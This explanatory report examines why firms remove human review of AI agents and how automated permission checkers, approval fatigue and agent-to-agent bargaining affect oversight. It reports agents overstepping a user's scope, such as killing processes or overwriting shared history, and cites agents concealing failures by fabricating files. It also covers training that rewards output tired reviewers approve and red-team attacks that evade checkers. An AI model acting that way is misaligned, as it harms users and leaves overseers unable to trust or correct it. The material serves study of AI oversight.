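The game is very simple. Real firms meet year after year, can copy each other's restraint as well as each other's cuts, and rarely know the payoffs. The gain from moving first also varies widely. If dropping review won more than 2 from the rival, a firm would gain by doing so even if it bore all the harm. Automating AI research may be an example. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that the first company to do it stands to gain a decisive advantage, which gives AI companies major incentives to take people out of the loop. If the advantage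 is decisive, ordinary liability would probably not deter them.

### Pressures that build over time

The quantities in the formula change over time. Kulveit and colleagues name four incentives that they expect to move an economy towards AI, and each makes human review either more expensive or less useful.

Competitive pressure is the best-known reason. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts that agents will become better and faster than people at choosing investments and running supply chains, so a company with strict human oversight would be at a significant disadvantage and might not survive. It argues that those who resist the pressure to reduce human involvement "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". That seems too strong as a general rule. The furniture maker's checks cost $150 more a day than they save, or about $39,000 over a year of 260 working days. A small workshop would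 notice that, but a large manufacturer, which spends far more on timber, wages and rent, would not go under. The prediction is more convincing for businesses that mostly sell decisions, such as trading or online advertising, or where a few seconds' delay loses the deal.

They also describe what they call scalability asymmetries. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, and the copy works without rest, whereas a human expert takes years to train. If the furniture maker's orders rise from 300 to 3,000 a day, the agent costs little more, but checking takes 150 hours a day instead of 15. The company would need about nineteen full-time reviewers instead of two. Each check costs the same as before, but a manager who could overlook two salaries would have to justify nineteen. Kulveit and colleagues add that investors will prefer firms that can grow without hiring, so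 a company that keeps its reviewers may also find it harder to raise money.

Governance gaps are differences in how the law treats workers and software. An employer of human staff must deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, and Kulveit and colleagues say that few equivalent costs apply to AI systems. They call this a "regulatory vacuum", which is somewhat overstated, because a company that uses agents must still obey contract, safety and data law. But the tax point holds wherever a government taxes a reviewer's wages but not the program that replaces the reviewer. The company then saves more than society does, because part of its saving is lost tax revenue.

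Companies and workers can stop investing in human skills before the technology meant to replace them works (anticipatory disinvestment). A company that expects an agent to take over purchasing in three years may decide not to train a new buyer now, and a young person may decide not to become one. Three years later, experienced buyers are scarcer and cost more, so human review seems less worthwhile than it would have otherwise. The expectation that agents would replace buyers has partly come true because people acted on it, even if the agent is less capable than expected.

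*Superintelligence Strategy* adds a feedback loop between firms. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that once AI sets the pace of business, companies need still more AI to keep up, and that attempts to maintain oversight only show how far business has moved beyond human understanding. In the formula, the cost of delay depends on how many other firms have already removed people. Suppose a harmful order costs the furniture maker $4,000, so that a check saves $2.00 and costs $1.50. The company therefore has its buyer check each order. Then its suppliers start using agents whose quotes expire after one minute, and waiting for the buyer costs an average of $1.00 per order. The check now costs $2.50, more than it saves, so the company drops it, although its agent has not become more reliable or its buyer less careful. The company then responds faster, which puts pressure on other firms.

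Hendrycks and colleagues extend the argument to armies. They say a government that removed AI from its forces would endanger the country's security, because a modern force without AI would be outmatched. This pressure is harder to resist than the pressure on businesses, because a state has no equivalent of settling for a smaller market share.

The strength of the loop must depend on the industry. Timber takes days or weeks to arrive, so a supplier has no physical reason to insist on an answer within a minute, and a large enough buyer could refuse to deal on those terms. Share prices, by contrast, change in a fraction of a second. Kulveit's and Hendrycks's groups both reason from incentives and provide little data on how quickly companies respond to them.

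### What companies have reported

Software companies provide most of the evidence so far. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users at its business customers who had let Claude Code's automated check replace approval prompts produced about 25% more pull requests (finished proposals to change a program). If even half of that gain is real, the prompts were substantially reducing these companies' output, and any manager who saw the figure would be tempted to remove them.

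The gain may be smaller than it appears. Anthropic sells the product, and the figure comes from people who chose to switch, who may already have been the keenest users, rather than from a trial that randomly assigned people to the prompts or the automated check. Counting pull requests also measures output, not value. Somebody still has to judge whether each change is good, and 25% more changes may mean 25% more work for that person.

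The customers that Anthropic describes had mostly moved human review to a later point in the work. Adobe uses agents to keep prices and promotions up to date on web pages for more than 90 countries, and its engineers review the finished changes. Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight, and people review the results in the morning. This can be sensible, because one careful look at a finished change may be worth more than forty hurried looks at commands. It works because a software change, unlike a signed contract or most payments, can be held and fully inspected before it takes effect.

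Approvals had tired engineers at Gusto, a payroll company, so much that they were tempted to bypass all the checks. Gusto adopted an automated check to prevent that, and since mid-May it has blocked something in about 10% of sessions. So a company may take people out of a decision in order to strengthen control, if the real alternative is no check at all.

Sometimes the supplier makes this calculation for its customers. Anthropic made the automated check the default for many Claude Code users and stopped charging for the extra computing it needs. Large corporate customers at first had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to review the change, though Anthropic planned to make it their default too. Garner Health switched all 550 of its employees to the new mode through a central setting. A single administrator can thus remove hundreds of people from thousands of small decisions,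 and the supplier can do so for many companies at once. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

There is less evidence about financial decisions. Gutierrez (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Spending. Are CFOs in Control?* that agents now make spending decisions in real time and that financial controls are falling behind. This matches the theory, but it comes from Bain, a consultancy that advises companies on such problems and benefits if finance chiefs worry about them. Independent surveys of finance chiefs would be much better evidence, but they seem scarce. It would be especially useful to know how many companies have raised the threshold above which a person must approve an agent's payment, and what happened to their losses afterwards.

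Google DeepMind is a harder case for the theory. As an AI company, it has unusually capable agents, staff who know how to use them and strong rivals, so competition should quickly remove people there if it does so anywhere. But Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concludes that AI research has not significantly accelerated from end to end, and that people remain involved even though AI is automating some of the work. Decrypt reported in October 2026, in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*, that AI wrote most of the company's production code but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

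The remaining changes, roughly one in eight, needed no human involvement, a much larger share than a company would have accepted a few years ago. The 88% figure also measures involvement rather than oversight, since a developer who tells an agent what to build has steered the change even if they never read the code. The share could stay at 88% while each developer steers five times as many changes and gives each one a fifth of the attention. The report is therefore good evidence that DeepMind still needs people, but weaker evidence that they would catch a harmful change.

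A month later, the emphasis was on AI's contribution. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) covers an interview in which the laboratory's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in its growing capabilities. Here the term means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next AI systems. Both accounts may be accurate, because AI can contribute a great deal while people still direct the work. A company also has reason to stress human involvement in a safety report, and AI's contribution when explaining why its products now come out faster.

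Practical difficulties also slow companies down. *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026) recounts a discussion among executives in which Microsoft's Katy George said that the company's internal roll-out of its Copilot assistant had lost momentum until engineers studied how salespeople worked. Rodrigo Madanes of the accounting firm EY described pilot projects that looked easy but became much harder to expand once privacy and compliance rules applied. These delays don't reverse the incentives, but they give people time to notice what is happening. That time may not last, because when an agent is fast, the person who approves its work often becomes the next bottleneck. Mills also observes that speeding up one part of a process can simply move the bottleneck.

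### Firms' own reasons to keep people involved

One objection to this argument is that companies already have good selfish reasons to stay in control. The furniture maker, for example, pays for its own bad contracts. Companies can also review some decisions without reviewing all of them. If a harmful order costs the furniture maker $20,000 instead of $2,000, a check is worth $10.00 at the same rates, so the company can check large or unusual orders and let the small ones through. Andon Labs did something similar when it let Luna order stock alone but had people review the dismissal of a worker.

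Banks and insurers are the most developed example. Maik Taro Wehmeyer, head of the financial software company Taktile, told Mills that building an agent has become fairly easy, but making one reliable and controllable enough for regulated work is much harder. An agent handling an insurance claim might read the documents and compare them with the customer's cover. Fixed rules then decide the routine claims, and a person handles the unusual ones. Institutions often start by automating a narrow group of simple cases and add more as the agent proves accurate. Before deploying the agent, they can test it on old cases with known correct outcomes. Afterwards, they can track the override rate, which is how often a person corrects the agent, and look for the kinds of case it keeps getting wrong.

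These institutions widen the agent's authority step by step, as the theory of gradual loss of control describes, but at each step they have evidence and can still go back. Wehmeyer also says that people should approve any change an agent proposes to the rules themselves and be able to reverse it. If most companies worked this way, they would remove people from decisions largely in line with how reliable the agents really were.

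Wehmeyer sells software for managing such decisions, so he has an interest in presenting them as both difficult and manageable, but he is frank about what can go wrong. The share of cases that an institution handles without a person is easy to measure, and leaders like to watch it. But he says it can rise while the business suffers, if the system begins "approving bad loans or paying claims it shouldn't". A manager whose bonus depends on the automation rate may therefore remove people even where the formula favours keeping them. He thinks the industry should most fear errors that look right, which neither a falling override rate nor a satisfied reviewer would reveal.

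Self-interest also protects some people better than others. A company guided by its own losses will tend to keep human reviewers where an agent might be too generous and remove them where it might be too harsh. An insurer loses money when it pays a false claim, so it has good reason to check payments closely. When it refuses a genuine claim, the customer loses and the insurer saves money, at least until someone complains. Turning away a reliable borrower similarly harms the borrower, although the lender also loses some interest.

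Other businesses may insist on human review even if the company doesn't care about it. An insurer that covers the furniture maker against bad orders could charge more if no person reviews them. An extra 60 cents per unreviewed order would raise the value of a check in the original example from $1.00 to $1.60, just enough to justify its cost. But if the policy pays 80% of each loss and the insurer doesn't ask about review, a harmful order costs the furniture maker only $400, which lowers the value of a check to 20 cents. Insurance therefore encourages human review only if the insurer can find out how the company supervises its agents and price the policy accordingly, which is difficult with a technology that has such a short record of losses.

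Auditors have long wanted companies to have different people order goods and approve payment, because that makes fraud harder. An auditor could apply the same principle to agents and refuse to accept accounts in which one agent does both. The company might respond by adding a second agent or by keeping an employee who signs whatever arrives. Either arrangement would leave a record of separate approval, but that approval may provide little control unless the auditor tests whether the approver ever catches anything.

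Customers could matter most, because they can make competition favour firms that keep human review. In the two-firm game, the firm that drops review wins 1 from its rival. Suppose instead that customers dislike unsupervised agents and take that 1 to the firm that keeps its reviewers. Even if the firms share all harm equally, a firm that drops review alone now gets 9, when it would have got 10 by keeping it. If its rival has already dropped review, it gets 9 by keeping review and 8 by dropping it. Each firm therefore does better by keeping people involved, whatever its rival does, without any change in the law. A large company choosing a bank can ask who approves its payments and write the answer into the contract. But someone buying a chair has no practical way to find out whether a person approved the order for the hinges, and will probably choose by price.

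## How human approval weakens and is handed to automated checks

The furniture maker's calculation treated the buyer's catch rate as fixed, but that rate can fall a long way even if the buyer keeps the same job and the same reject button.

### How approval becomes a habit

People get into the habit of approving requests without reading them after many turn out to be harmless. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. But at that rate, reading a prompt before approving it rarely changes the answer. A buyer who has approved 300 orders for hinges without regret will probably approve the next order just as quickly, even if it is for something else.

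Many approval prompts also give users little information for judging the request. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 incidents that Zhong and colleagues collected, and in 31 reports the user had approved a command without being able to tell what it would do to their files. For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it allows everything in the script to run. Similarly, to make an informed decision, a buyer who sees only "Pay invoice 4471, $1,240" would have to find the order, the delivery note and the price they paid last time.

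Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes people even less likely to reject a request. Mitchell and colleagues list it alongside anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Approval prompts nearly always present the agent's decision first. For example, a buyer may be asked to approve a supplier the agent has already chosen, and must then find a reason to object.

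The reviewer also gradually loses situation awareness, an understanding of what is going on and what it implies. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in factories and power plants. Operators who ran a plant by hand came into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system lacks that understanding. Similarly, an order for 4,000 hinges may look fine to a buyer who doesn't know that the agent ordered 3,000 the day before.

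Bainbridge's central irony is that designers automate a task because people do it badly, then ask people to check that the machine is doing it well. Even highly motivated people can watch a screen for only about half an hour if very little happens on it. Requiring the operator to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators' skills also fade without practice, yet they usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

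Unlike the plant operator, who has too little to do, the buyer gets requests all day. But dangerous events are rare in both jobs, so neither gets much practice at recognising them.

### A feedback loop through training

Mitchell and colleagues describe how weak review could also change the agents. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and often judge deployed agents by how many tasks they complete and how rarely users object. An alert reviewer might reject a vague plan that a tired one approves. If the developer counts the tired reviewer's approval as success, training will favour whatever tired people accept, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. Later reviewers then find it easier to approve without thinking, and the developer learns even less from their approvals.

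This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever an action that wins approval is not the correct, examined action the developer wants. Approval is easy to measure. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and have not measured it. It should be weaker where developers train on tasks with a known answer, such as whether a program runs, and stronger where a person's approval is the only signal. Mitchell and colleagues also cite research in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files. An agent that could predict what its reviewer never opens could hide problems there.

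People may adapt to approving agents' actions, as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues respond that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions partway through a long plan. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't settle whether reviewers improve with practice. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted their agents more often than beginners did, which may mean they had adapted a little.

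### What reviewers catch

To test whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did no damage because only the text had changed.

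143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The check's block rate stayed the same.

That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but even the fresh testers missed about 83% of the commands, so fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have picked up the habit of clicking through prompts in earlier work. The setting may also have made them careless, since the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose. The decline could also be partly a selection effect, if the testers who got through 50 prompts were the fastest clickers to begin with.

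The experiment tested people and the automated check on the same commands, so neither had an easier set. It is much weaker evidence of how an engineer would behave with their own company's database. The commands were also clearly dangerous, and an automated check probably does better on those than on commands whose danger depends on context.

The check blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 of the 116 that the check missed, so both missed 110. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only about 5% of those it missed. The second figure rests on just six cases, but it suggests that commands the check misses tend to get past people too. If one of these testers had reviewed everything the check allowed, the catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

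Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on how explicitly the user had asked for the action and on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, where 7 corresponds to deleting rows from a live database. The agent did harm of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, and in 2.4% of those in "auto mode", in which the automated check replaces most approval prompts.

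These sessions involved real work, unlike the tester experiment. But users chose their own settings, and they may keep manual approval for riskier jobs, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If the pipeline flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm found this way would occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which reverses the ranking. The true shares may well be similar, but the comparison cannot show that the check caused the difference.

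### Attention as a limited budget

If requests tire reviewers, asking them about more actions can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first C requests and then gets worse. The chance that the reviewer judges request number ℓ correctly is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Each request beyond the reviewer's capacity, C, lowers reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, has a 50% chance of catching one at request 50, and reaches the 20% minimum at request 65.

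Suppose the furniture maker's agent makes 100 orders a day and sends them all to a buyer with this capacity. If the harmful orders are spread evenly through the day, the buyer catches about 56% of them. Now suppose an automated filter sends the buyer only the 50 orders it rates most suspicious. The buyer catches about 87% of the harmful orders they see. If those 50 include 80% of all the harmful orders, the company catches about 70% overall, which is better than sending the buyer every order. If they include only 60%, the company catches about 52% and would have done better to send all 100.

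Turan applied the model to 125 actions by coding agents, most of them chosen to be hard to judge. At a capacity of 25, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending only the riskiest 64% let 42% through. At a capacity of 50, sending every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through. The best result was 22%, from sending only the riskiest 72%.

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. In Turan's simulation, when a guard sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, an attacker who hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones succeeds 40% of the time. When the guard sends only 26%, the success rate stays at zero until the attacker adds about 100 harmless actions.

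Turan says that these results come from a model, not a study of people. Given how the model assumes reviewers tire, it is unsurprising that reviewing only some actions works best. The model also optimistically assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% early on. If real reviewers start that low, saving their attention for the riskiest actions will help only modestly, because they catch little even when fresh.

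### Handing approval to a second model

Anthropic introduced its automated check as a preview on 24 March 2026 and released it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps on these plans, so the check is spreading beyond programmers.

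Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the system checks an agent's actions. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check, partly because the user can review such edits later. Most other actions, including shell commands and the creation of sub-agents, go to a second model that allows or blocks them. This model first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then examines anything it flagged more closely. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. The engineers left out the explanations so that the agent could not persuade the second model to approve an action, and the results because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent has to stop and involve a person.

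Automated checks don't get tired, and they have stopped some serious mistakes. At Anthropic, one blocked an agent that was trying to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later attacked the same check and shared which attacks had worked. After Anthropic made changes, the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7%.

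In a test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack a Claude model with hidden instructions succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no check at all, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves rather than the check.

The check is weaker when an agent is trying to help but goes too far. In an earlier test by Anthropic, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, but missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. In most of the misses engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed change does not give an agent permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

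Independent researchers have tested automated permission checkers on tasks in which the user's aim is clear but the limits are not. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built a set of 128 such tasks in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, and Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used them to test three products in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The checkers approved 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 78 of 84 in OpenAI's Codex and 28 of 35 in Alibaba's Qwen Code. They also blocked many permitted actions. Codex's checker, for example, blocked 7% of the forbidden actions and 10% of the permitted ones, so its decisions did not help distinguish between them.

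Those figures are compatible with the 89% because the tasks differ. A command to wipe a disk looks dangerous on any computer, but a command to delete old experiment files looks fine unless the checker knows that they belong to a colleague and that the user meant only their own. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A more capable checker cannot reliably guess such a rule, and Yang and colleagues found that stronger models did not consistently help. The user might know the rule, which gives human approval an advantage if they read the prompt. Nobody gave these actions to human reviewers, so it is unclear how often they would have caught them.

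### More actions, more misses

The automated check caught a far larger share of dangerous commands than Anthropic's testers did, but total harm could still rise if agents propose more of them. At the testers' rate, human review lets through about 86 of every 100 dangerous commands. If automated approval leads people to use agents so much more that the agents propose 1,000 dangerous commands instead of 100, the check lets through about 110.

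The testers missed 86.4% and the check missed 11.0%, so the break-even point is an increase of just under eight times. The 25% rise in finished changes that Anthropic reported among its business customers is far below that, but finished changes are an imperfect measure of how much agents do. An engineer at Nuro, quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to. People may also give agents riskier work, or use them for jobs where they previously used none.

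A less accurate check would lower the break-even point. If it missed 54% of dangerous actions, as Claude Code's did on the ambiguous tasks, an increase of about 60% would cancel its advantage over a reviewer who misses 86%. This assumes people would do as badly on those tasks as they did in the tester experiment, and they might do better.

The right comparison also depends on what users would otherwise do. Gusto's engineers were tempted to have no check, so even a mediocre one was an improvement. For a careful reviewer who catches half of all dangerous commands, an increase of about four and a half times would cancel the benefit of switching.

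### When agent and checker make the same mistake

A second model is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the rate of shared error is

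p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the furniture maker tests two models on descriptions of bad orders. One wrongly accepts 10% of them and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept only 0.5% of the bad orders. If the second model errs only on orders that the first also gets wrong, both accept 5%, so the second catches only half of the first one's mistakes. If the correlation between their errors is 0.3, both accept about 2.5%, five times what a company would expect if it assumed independence.

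Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found that choosing a checker from another developer did little to reduce shared errors. When they read the models' judgements from their internal activity, pairing different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when they read the activity in another way. Making the checker more accurate may therefore help more than making it more different from the first model. In the furniture maker's example, reducing the correlation from 0.3 to 0.2 lowers shared errors to about 1.8%, while halving the second model's error rate lowers them to about 1.7%.

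These models judged fixed statements, whereas a checker judges an action that an agent has proposed, so the checker's errors may be more closely linked to the agent's. The agent has usually proposed the action because its interpretation of the request allows it, and a checker that interprets the request the same way will approve. In the test by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used one model as both agent and checker, and Claude Code used two closely related ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' errors have become more alike as models have become more capable. If that continues, errors will become rarer but harder for another model to catch.

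Someone also has to oversee the automated check. Bainbridge asked who notices when an alarm system stops working, and the question is harder when the alarm depends on judgement. Users may complain when a false block interrupts them, but a missed action produces no message, so they learn of it only from the damage. This gives suppliers a commercial reason to prefer a lenient check. The second stage of Anthropic's check, for example, reduced false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% of ordinary actions, but raised the share of real overreach that the check missed from 6.6% to 17%. That trade-off may be sensible, because constant interruptions would push people back to having no check, but most customers can't tell whether it is.

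Checkers can also be inconsistent. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's checker the same 24 out-of-scope actions three times, it approved 13, then 10, then 16 of them. Outside researchers currently do much of the testing that finds such faults, and their results can go out of date whenever the supplier changes the model.

### Setting limits instead of approving actions

Defenders of automated checks can reply that oversight changes form instead of disappearing. People stop approving individual commands and focus on plans, limits and finished work. The best evidence is that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission prompts, so they evidently read some of what it shows them. The Nuro engineer also seems to choose sensibly where to pay attention. He uses auto mode for all his own coding, but returns to manual approval when the agent reviews a colleague's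 work on his behalf.

A rejected plan isn't necessarily a sign of safety, because the user may just have wanted a different design. *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a 2026 survey of 203 developers, found that developers mostly stepped in to correct misunderstood tasks, not to stop risky actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Approval rates for plans vary. *Waypoint* (2026) cites a coding tool whose users approved 82% of its plans, and notes that approval alone doesn't show how carefully users read them.

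Even reading an agent's plan carefully helps only if the agent follows it. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), several developers treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, so they briefly reviewed the plan instead of reviewing the code at length. That review would miss an agent that departed from its plan halfway through.

The evidence for explicit limits is stronger. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to each request limiting which objects the agent could change, for example to files owned by a certain person. They then had the checkers review the same actions again.

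| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the agents themselves received the explicit rules and repeated the tasks, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. But the researchers had derived these rules from the correct answers, so they were complete, which a busy user's rules rarely are. Clear rules also don't help if the checker overrides them. In one run, Codex's checker rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and still approved 16 of them.

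It is also uncertain whether ordinary people would write such rules. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action individually and blocked about 60% of the overreach. A second group had an automated reviewer that referred doubtful actions to them. It referred all seven overreaching actions, but the participants approved 46% of them.

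A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask" rather than "allow" or "never", which postponed those decisions until the agent made a request. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the overreach, less than either of the others, although the difference from the automated reviewer was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

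The actions were fairly mild and no real money was at stake, so people might be stricter in their own lives. But "ask" was a popular choice even for private data, where every request in the simulation overreached and choosing "never" would have had no downside for participants. Some participants had said beforehand that the assistant should never do a particular thing, then approved it when asked. The people who wrote their own rules reported feeling about as much in control as everyone else.

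## What happens when agents bargain for people

A purchase is harder to review when two agents negotiate its price. Suppose the furniture maker's agent is buying 10,000 hinges and may pay up to $2.00 each, while the supplier's agent may accept $1.40 or more. The agents can agree on any price between these limits. The furniture maker pays $4,000 more at $1.90 than at $1.50, but both prices pass a check that compares the invoice with the spending limit.

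### How two agents reach a deal

Most experiments use a simple set-up. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a buyer's agent express interest in a real product, such as a car or a house, and make a first offer. The two agents then took turns writing ordinary messages until the buyer accepted or gave up, or 30 rounds had passed. The researchers gave both agents the retail price, but gave only the seller's agent the wholesale cost and only the buyer's agent the budget. A separate model read each exchange to identify the latest price and whether there was a deal.

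When agents bargain in ordinary language, it can be unclear what they have agreed, so some systems add a structured contract to every message. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such system, a test environment called AgenticPay. Two agents have a deal there only when both have proposed identical contracts, including terms such as delivery time and the right to return goods.

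The principal can brief the agent before the bargaining, answer its questions during it, and approve or refuse the deal at the end. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this helps in 11,200 simulated negotiations, with another AI model playing the user. When the user took part throughout, that side's payout was 13.7% higher on average than when the agent had only a written description of what the user wanted. A briefing alone produced about half of that gain. There was no gain when the user answered every question with a phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", which suggests that an approver who accepts every deal without scrutiny also adds little to the bargaining.

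The simulated user was a capable model, so part of the gain may come from a second model's advice. A real buyer might give worse advice, or might know things that nobody had written down. The gain ranged from 19.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, to a statistically insignificant 1.7% for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.

If the average gain carried over to the furniture maker, whether it was worth consulting the buyer would depend on the size of the order. On an order where bargaining earns the company $300, an extra 13.7% is about $41, which pays for more than an hour of the buyer's time at $30 an hour. On an order where bargaining earns $3, the extra is 41 cents, which is less than a minute of the buyer's time costs.

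### Project Deal

In December 2025 Anthropic let agents bargain over real belongings without anyone approving the deals. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees in San Francisco volunteered and received a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents posted advertisements on Slack, the office messaging service, and haggled for a week. They could not consult anyone during a negotiation. Anthropic added that it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

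The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods that included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. This was one of four parallel markets with the same people and belongings. In two of them, including the real one, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's leading model. In the other two, each participant's agent had an even chance of running on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Anthropic could therefore compare the prices of the same item when different models bought or sold it.

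Opus earned $2.68 more per item than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, or about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, agents for the same two people agreed on $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku was selling and $65 when Opus was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic acknowledges that the estimated price differences may be somewhat inflated if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

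The people with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. They chose after seeing the results of all four markets, whereas an ordinary customer would see only one result and have nothing to compare it with.

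This evidence has weaknesses. The survey had only 28 people, at least 20 of whom would have had to prefer Opus for the result to be statistically significant, so it could easily have missed a modest preference. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one side to unfair to the other, so opposite complaints could cancel out in the average. People may also not care about $2.50 on a second-hand item. They would presumably look harder at a salary or the price of a house, though they might still have nothing to compare it with.

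Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to prices. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After accounting for the higher asking prices, Anthropic found a difference of about $1, which could be chance. Buyers who gave aggressive instructions did not pay less. The agents did follow instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck. A principal who sees an agent obey an instruction could wrongly assume that the instruction is improving the deals.

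Most participants said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. They got rid of things they did not want without haggling. The agents made some odd mistakes. One bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had, and another claimed to have been busy moving into a new home. The volunteers worked for the company that makes the agents and were trading with colleagues, so they were probably more forgiving than strangers would be.

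In a larger follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees in six offices exchanged books through their agents. After a five-minute chat with their owners, the agents ranked pairs of books as their owners did 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their owners, not because they traded badly. Anthropic reran the trading dozens of times and again found that the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

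### Which mistakes better models avoid

The older models that Zhu and colleagues tested made cruder mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, while the other seven models did so in less than 5%. Some buyers' agents paid more than the list price. Typically, the seller's agent asked for the budget, the buyer's agent revealed it despite instructions to avoid doing so, and the seller's agent then raised the price towards that figure. Other agents kept haggling until they ran out of rounds, even though the seller's agent had already named its lowest price.

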